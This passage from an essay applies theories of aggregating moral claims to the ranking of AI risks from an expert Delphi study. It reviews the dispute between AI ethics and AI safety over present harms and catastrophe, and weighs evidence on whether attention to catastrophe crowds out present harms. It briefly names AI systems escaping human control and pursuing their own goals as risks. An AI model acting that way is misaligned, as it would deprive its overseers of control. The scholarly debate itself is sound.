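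Both versions of the relevance view rank the patients and the savings higher relative to the small losses than full aggregation does. They disagree about whether these present harms also come before the catastrophe, and the answer depends heavily on the threshold. On the ex ante version, if claims count when they are at least one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest competing claim, the patients still come first, but the catastrophe programme moves up to second and the savings drop to last. If the threshold is one hundred-thousandth, the catastrophe programme comes first.

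At the original threshold of one hundredth, a ten-point cut in the risk of catastrophe would count against deaths that are certain only if the catastrophe killed about one person in ten, or 800 million people. The tournament forecasters considered a disaster of that size. Even if a programme removed all of the risk at their highest estimate, 0.35%, each person's claim would be only 350, far below the 10,000 needed.

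Another reason the patients rank first is that the hospital has a list of their names. Suppose instead that the faulty tool will kill 300 of ten million kidney patients, nobody knows which, and that the scammers will rob 20,000 of 300 million adults. Each kidney patient now has an ex ante claim of 30, and each adult has a claim of about 0.7. No claim is strong enough to exclude any other, so the relevance view gives the same ranking of the programmes as full aggregation, and so does Francis's version. The patients stay ahead of the small losses only on the stricter ex post view.

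Most present harms are like the second case. We can be sure that some people will suffer them this year without being sure that any particular person will. Someone who concludes that present harms deserve priority on the ex ante view because they are certain has confused these two kinds of certainty.

In the real ranking, "overreliance and unsafe use", which came 20th for severity, is the clearest candidate to rise. It includes people who confide in a chatbot and then kill themselves, and one expert thought such suicides would probably become more common. "Unequal performance across groups" would rise for the same reason. An expert compared it to a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss transplants, and suggested that this could cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. False information would fall if most of its score comes from trivial errors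 and small scams, though dangerous medical advice would not. Fraud would have to be split, with stolen life savings near the top and $20 scams at the bottom.

### Present harms or catastrophe?

People who work on AI ethics mostly study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. People who work on AI safety often worry more about catastrophes, such as engineered epidemics or AI systems that escape human control. The two groups overlap, but they have argued publicly about priorities, especially since March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

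Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models replied to that letter. They wrote that the harms of AI, by which they meant exploited workers, fake media and the concentration of power, are "real and present" and come from the companies that deploy it. Part of their reason is about probability, since these harms, unlike the letter's scenarios, are certain. But they also object that talk of future machines lets today's companies avoid responsibility. No theory about adding up claims can settle that objection, because it concerns who is doing wrong.

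Joy Buolamwini, who exposed errors in commercial face analysis software, argues in *Unmasking AI* (2023) that existing systems can kill people slowly, for example by denying them health care, housing or work. Her argument depends on how serious these harms are and doesn't require adding up minor ones, so a limited aggregator can accept it completely.

In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk of extinction, so estimates of it are just feelings expressed as numbers. Saeri and colleagues concede something similar about their own survey, in which experts disagreed most about risks with the least historical precedent, such as power centralization and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

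On the other side, the argument that relies most on numbers is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he supposes that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. This argument needs full aggregation, or something close to it, because it adds up tiny chances over an enormous number of people. It fails on the relevance view with ex ante claims.

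Most public warnings about AI don't rely on the interests of future generations. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". If the chance of extinction is a few per cent and we can remove most of it, each living person has a claim that may count even against someone else's certain death, so there is no need to appeal to future generations. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is then about the facts, and people with the same view of aggregation can still disagree.

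The experts in the Delphi study gave all these kinds of reasons when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. One chose biased systems, scams and the loss of a shared reality because they are "unfolding right now". Another chose risks that might be impossible to reverse and deliberately left out very likely ones that governments and engineers can probably reduce soon, such as privacy breaches. The answers varied widely. Only 26.8% of the experts chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% chose the second, power centralization.

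The two most frequent choices also don't belong neatly to either side. Power centralization worries people in AI ethics because companies already have too much influence, and people in AI safety because it could become permanent. Weapons already kill people in Ukraine. On the accumulative view of existential risk, a present harm can also be an early stage of a disaster.

### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

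A government that can both protect transplant patients and prevent engineered epidemics doesn't need to rank the two. The dispute about priorities therefore depends partly on whether talk of catastrophe takes attention and resources away from present harms, as critics of AI safety often say.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in "Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

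That is good evidence about how the public reacts to headlines. But worry isn't scarce like money. A reader can worry about two things at once, while a minister with one bill to introduce this year must choose its subject. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of several years of news.

Erich Grunewald had considered other evidence in an essay on the same question at the end of 2023. He looked at policy, web searches, the online followings of prominent AI ethics researchers and donations to groups that work on current harms. He found little sign that the attention to existential risk that year had harmed any of them. But interest in AI of every kind was growing quickly, so a distraction could have slowed the growth of interest in present harms without reversing it.

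In "Mind the Gap!" (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied who works with whom across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If the two groups consist mostly of different people, a new safety project may not take many researchers from ethics, but the groups could still be competing for the same grants.

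Journalists have reported on the Delphi study as evidence that some AI risks are neglected. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* says public debate has fixated on science fiction while slower harms build up. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* argues that governments respond quickly to security threats but much less urgently to unfairness, job losses and concentrated power. Its example of a quick response is a US executive order on early government access to advanced models, issued after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed.

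The example shows that officials responded to a security scare, but not that they would have passed a rule on fairness without it. The EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act is just as hard to interpret. It postponed the duties on hiring tools but not the rules for the most powerful models, which looks like crowding out, yet it also added the ban on sexual deepfake tools.

Some measures help with both small and grave harms. Saeri and colleagues note that a single model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard built into the model may reduce several risks at once. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* recommends binding rules, with liability or compulsory insurance, because a company that slows down for safety falls behind its rivals. A liability rule could compensate a wrongly evicted tenant and also deter a company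 from releasing a model carelessly.

Conflicts are more likely inside organisations with fixed staff. A company's safety team may have to choose between a better filter for biology questions and better detection of suicidal users, and a regulator may have ten inspectors for everything. None of this research tracks inspectors' hours or safety teams' workloads. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask their experts what it would cost to reduce each risk, or which measures would work. A regulator would need to know both before the ranking could help it assign inspectors.
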